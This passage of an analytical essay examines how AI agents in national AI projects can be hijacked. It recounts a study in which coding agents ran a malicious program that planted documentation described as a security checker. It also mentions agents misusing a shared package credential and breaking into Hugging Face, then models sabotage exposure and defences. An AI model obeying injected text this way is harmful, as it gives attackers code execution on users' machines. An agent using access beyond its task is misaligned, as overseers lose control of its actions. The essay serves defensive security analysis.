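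Agents that search for vulnerabilities are also exposed to injection. In *Friendly Fire* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute added a malicious program to a copy of an open-source library, along with documentation that described the program as the project's own security checker. They then asked coding agents to test the library's security. The agents trusted the documentation and ran the program, which let the attacker execute code on the user's machine.

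The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both products ran in their standard configuration, with no plugins or MCP servers, and in modes where a model, instead of a person, approves most commands. The researchers had written the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models unchanged. Sonnet 5 sometimes noticed that the added files weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both still ran it.

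AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate, so the result can't be compared with the injection tests on other models. AI Now stopped the demonstration once the malicious program had run, and didn't try to escape a sandbox or spread through a network. It contacted Anthropic and OpenAI, although this kind of attack falls outside their disclosure policies, and its account records no reply from either. Both companies have since released new models, which may resist this version of the attack.

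The AI Now Institute advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if its output informs security decisions. It doubts that human approval would help much, because people who approve commands all day stop reading them. It recommends not using AI agents at all for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

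Defenders who use these agents think refusing them would be more dangerous. Anthropic says it reviews its own code with Claude and has found it "extremely effective" at securing its systems. Anthropic is judging a product it sells, but Mozilla's repairs show the benefit can be real. Stenberg, who is no enthusiast for AI-written reports, thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same problems.

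AI Now answers that nobody has yet shown that AI gives attackers enough of an advantage to justify these risks. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and a model has written 948 kernel exploits in ten days. AI Now's warning about where the agents run still applies. An agent that checks an outside library shouldn't run on a machine that holds a developer's credentials or can reach a training cluster.

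A project could run these checks on a disposable machine with no keys and no route to the internal network. An attacker would then need a sandbox escape as well as an injection, though AI Now rightly objects that sandboxes have flaws of their own. Isolation does less to protect the agent's verdict. A hijacked agent could report that a poisoned library is safe, and the project would then install it. So a clean report from an agent shouldn't be enough to admit outside code, but a report of a flaw is still useful because someone can test whether the flaw is real.

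## Whether automation helps or hurts a national project against sabotage

A national project must plan for attacks by rival states, and strategists disagree about how much those attacks could achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues, who think sabotage would be relatively easy, list cyberattacks that poison data, corrupt a model's weights, disrupt the software that handles faulty processors, or interfere with cooling and power. They think spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Agents that maintain a training cluster presumably already work with the fault-handling software, so a saboteur who hijacked one might not need a separate flaw to reach that software.

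In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney argue that cyberattacks alone might not stop a project, because its developers could rebuild and move training to other sites. They also think fear of retaliation might deter a state from attacking, since US nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. That fear should matter less for a deniable attack, such as hostile text on a public web page.

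*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose authors speak only for themselves, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the threshold that would trigger sabotage: a rival can't get the dangerous AI without crossing it, others can monitor it, and both sides understand it. The other four are that the attacker has credible means, the attacker has credible will, the threatened loss exceeds the gain, and the rival responds to the prospect of loss at all.

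Abecassis doubts in particular that sabotage would be effective. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy, so sabotage would probably only delay them. He notes that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them, but halted neither.

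Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a rival that expects it has to spend resources on protection. They also call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". Both sides therefore accept that sabotage could cause delay and disagree mainly about whether the prospect of delay would deter anyone. A project's security staff have to prevent the delay either way.

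Automated research comes up in this debate mostly as something that might provoke an attack. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as a red line. He and Khoja distinguish this from today's AI-assisted research and expect full automation to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Abecassis objects that automation increases gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the line, and that the final stage might be too fast for rivals to respond. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that a state might mistake a rival's normal activity for a threat and attack unnecessarily.

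Neither these four essays nor the deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* considers whether a saboteur could get in through a project's own agents. But if Hendrycks is right about the red line, automating a national project gives rivals more reason to attack it and may also give them more ways to do so. From outside, a project whose agents write most of the code might look fully automated even if people still direct the research.

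### A simple model

Suppose a project has *N* openings that a saboteur might use, such as software flaws, exposed keys and employees who would take a bribe. AI defences close a share *r* of them. Automation adds *A* new openings, and the defences close a share *s* of those. An opening into an agent may reach further than an ordinary one, so each new opening counts *w* times as much as an old one. The project's exposure, which started at *N*, becomes

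*N*(1 − *r*) + *wA*(1 − *s*)

As an invented example, suppose a project has 100 openings for sabotage (*N* = 100) and automation removes 70% of them (*r* = 0.7), leaving 30. Automation also adds 40 new openings (*A* = 40), and the project closes 30% of those (*s* = 0.3), leaving 28. If a new opening counts the same as an old one (*w* = 1), exposure falls from 100 to 58, and the project is much safer than before. If a new opening counts three times as much (*w* = 3), exposure rises to 114, and the project is worse off.

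The answer changes at *w* = 2.5, where the 28 new openings count for as much as the 70 that the defences closed. It also depends on the other inputs. At *w* = 3, for example, raising *s* from 30% to about 42% would bring the exposure back to 100. The example sets *r* above *s* because prompt injection is harder to patch than an ordinary flaw, but the published results on AI defences include no value for either.

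Of the inputs, the weight *w* probably varies most between projects. Projects also control it most directly, because they decide what their agents may do. An agent that can only label bug reports might have a weight well below 1, while one that can change settings on any machine in a cluster might have a weight of 10.

Comparing the result with 100 makes automation look safer than it is, however, because a project can use AI to search its code for flaws without handing its research to agents. Its exposure would then be 30, and automating the research would raise it to 58 or 114. Automation could bring exposure below 30 only by removing openings that the defences leave, mainly by reducing the number of people a foreign service could recruit. Even at *w* = 1, it would have to remove 28 of those 30 openings to break even. A state might still choose to automate for speed and accept the extra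 risk.

### One working route is enough

Exposure is a total across all openings, but a saboteur needs only one that works. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds through at least one opening, assuming the same independent chance of finding and using each.

| Attacker's chance at each opening | 100 openings | 58 openings | 30 openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
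| 2% | 87% | 69% | 45% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 96% |

Closing openings reduces the risk from a weak attacker almost in proportion to the number closed, but going from 100 openings to 58 barely reduces the risk from an attacker with a 10% chance of success at each one. A national project has to worry most about strong attackers, so it may gain more from making every opening harder to use, or from limiting what an attacker can reach through it. The table probably overstates the risk from agents that run the same model, since a malicious text that fails on one copy will tend to fail on the others.

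Attackers can also chain openings. Suppose an attack takes three steps: getting an agent to read hostile text, altering something that another system relies on, and reaching the training run. With ten openings at each step, there are up to 1,000 routes. If automation adds four more at each step, there are up to 2,744. But closing openings at every step also has a multiplied effect, which can help the defender just as much. If AI defences then close 70% of the old openings and 30% of the new ones at each step, about 195 routes remain.

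A project can do better still by finding a step that many routes share. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly went through one package service, which OpenAI later removed from the research environment. A broadly privileged agent helps attackers, because whoever hijacks it can skip steps. If an agent can both read outside papers and change a training run, the three-step attack becomes a single step, which is one reason to expect a large *w*.

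### What backups can recover

Going back to a saved copy limits the damage from successful sabotage. If a 90-day training run loses two days in every ten to sabotage, it finishes after about 112 days, a delay of 25%. A project might reasonably accept that. If agents had doubled the speed of all its work and sabotage delayed all of it by 25%, the project would still be 1.6 times as fast as before automation.

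This calculation works only for damage that staff notice quickly. If an attacker starts tampering on day 20 and staff find out on day 80, the project loses 60 days of training, and staff need a clean copy from before day 20. They also have to work out when the tampering began, because a copy from day 40 would contain the damage too.

Abecassis's point about tracking performance applies best to faults that make a model visibly worse, and a backdoor may not do that. The agents that run the training shouldn't be able to delete or alter the saved copies of the model, or one hijacked agent could damage both the run and the copies needed to repair it.

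### Which comes first, agents or defences

The order of deployment changes the risk during the transition, even if the final exposure is the same. With *w* = 3, a project that deploys agents before AI defences starts with an exposure of 220, which falls to 114 once the defences are working. If the project deploys the defences first, its exposure falls to 30, then rises to 114 when it adds the agents. An attacker who gets in while the agents are running without AI defences might leave a hidden account or a poisoned dataset that outlasts the repairs.

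Projects have an incentive to deploy agents before building defences, which is the riskier order. Agents produce useful work on the first day, while the benefit of a defence is harder to see because it consists of preventing attacks. OpenAI, for example, removed its shared package credential from new workloads only after agents had misused it.

### What a state can change, and what it costs

A state can reduce the hostile text that reaches agents by having the project keep a curated mirror, an internal collection of papers, code and documentation that staff or software have screened. Agents read the mirror instead of the live web. An outsider then can't change a page after someone has checked it, and if the project later discovers a hostile document, it can look up which agents read that exact version.

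Reviewing the documents may not take many people. If the mirror takes in 2,000 documents a day, an automatic screen flags 3% of them, and a person needs 20 minutes for each flagged document, the work takes 20 hours a day, or about three people. The larger problem is that the agents can't read anything left out of the mirror. An agent tracing an error may need a forum post or an old version of a library that nobody thought to include, and it then has to stop and ask for it.

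Screening could still let through a plausible false claim, and agents might trust it more because it came from the approved collection. The mirror would also become a target, since anyone who could alter it could reach every agent in the project.

A fixed waiting period, like the one that would have kept out the tampered Cline release, could apply to papers as well as software. The wait delays little work when an experiment takes months, but it delays more as research speeds up. If agents do a month's research in a week, a one-week wait holds up as much work as a one-month wait did before.

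Delays also hold up security fixes, so a project needs a faster path for those. An attacker might then describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Staff could check that the new version changes only the flawed code before they let it through early, but checking a large update might take longer than the delay.

The third measure is to have one agent read outside material without the power to change anything, and a second agent make changes without seeing the original text. In the invented example above, if this cut *w* from 3 to 1.5, exposure would fall from 114 to 72. The protection depends on what passes between the two agents. A form that accepts only numbers and choices from a fixed list gives an attacker much less room to influence the second agent than a free-text summary does, though the reading agent can still report a false number.

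Separation slows the work because the acting agent can't look at the paper when something goes wrong and has to send a question back, then wait for an answer in the required format. CapScope's similar division of permissions roughly doubled the time for small coding jobs, and open-ended research would probably need more questions. A project could keep strict separation for agents that work on large training runs and let agents running small, disposable experiments read more freely.

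A government can pay for some of this. *AI Security Priorities* proposes public investment in protections that a single company can't justify commercially. It also calls for detailed, auditable permissions for agents that deal with outside systems, which suggests the experts it consulted consider existing permissions inadequate. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. A government could also fund one mirror for several laboratories, although a single poisoned document could then reach all of them.

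Hendrycks and Khoja argue that thorough protection would make a project much less competitive. A state that fears falling behind may therefore skip it, even though falling behind and being sabotaged could have the same result. Protection might also alarm rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their largest datacentres, so that each side's project stays vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which a state hardens its project, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation, though they call this risky. Screening papers is much less conspicuous than building a datacentre underground and also protects against ordinary criminals, so it seems unlikely to provoke anyone.

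### The US Genesis Mission

In November 2025, the United States launched the Genesis Mission, a large research programme under the Department of Energy, which runs the country's national laboratories. The Mission applies AI to science and engineering, and its published plans include the use of agents. It relies partly on models from AI companies. It doesn't aim to train the most capable general models, so it is only a partial guide to how a national project would work.

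The founding order, published in the Federal Register (2025), calls for a computing platform with AI agents that explore possible designs. A presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) shows separate agents for forming hypotheses, designing experiments, setting up simulations and running automated laboratories, and describes the platform as running "closed, self-reinforcing loops". Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe combining the AI industry's frontier models with the Department of Energy's own expertise. The first year has 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

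The department demonstrated the platform in a recorded video in July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that users can choose a model, generate a key and start work without waiting for procurement. They can use the department's MCP tools or connect tools they have built. Partners, including private companies, use single sign-on through their own institutions. Single sign-on should make it easier to cut off a compromised account everywhere at once, but until someone does, the account may give an attacker access to many services. The July awards alone involved 342 institutions, and an attacker may find it easiest to get in through the one with the weakest security.

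Security has been part of the plans from the start. The order gave the energy secretary until the end of March 2026 to lay out a cybersecurity strategy for the platform's datasets, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Darío Gil, the Mission's director, told FedScoop that its teams simulate AI attacks on their own systems and then improve the defences. He didn't say whether the simulated attacks include hostile text in the papers and data that agents read.

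According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, the platform will operate in open, restricted and classified environments, with security for data and models at each level. This separation could keep a hijacked agent in the open environment away from classified work, provided that everything it produces is checked before moving to a more secure environment. The fact sheet also says that new kinds of agents, models and datasets will be easy to integrate, and an attacker could tamper with any of them.

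The department also has a testbed, Mjölnir, for attacking AI models that help operate the electricity grid and measuring how they fail (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). Similar tests of the Mission's own agents would need to cover whole loops as well as single models. If the agent that runs a laboratory carries out whatever the hypothesis agent proposes, dividing the work between them gives little protection unless something checks the proposals first.
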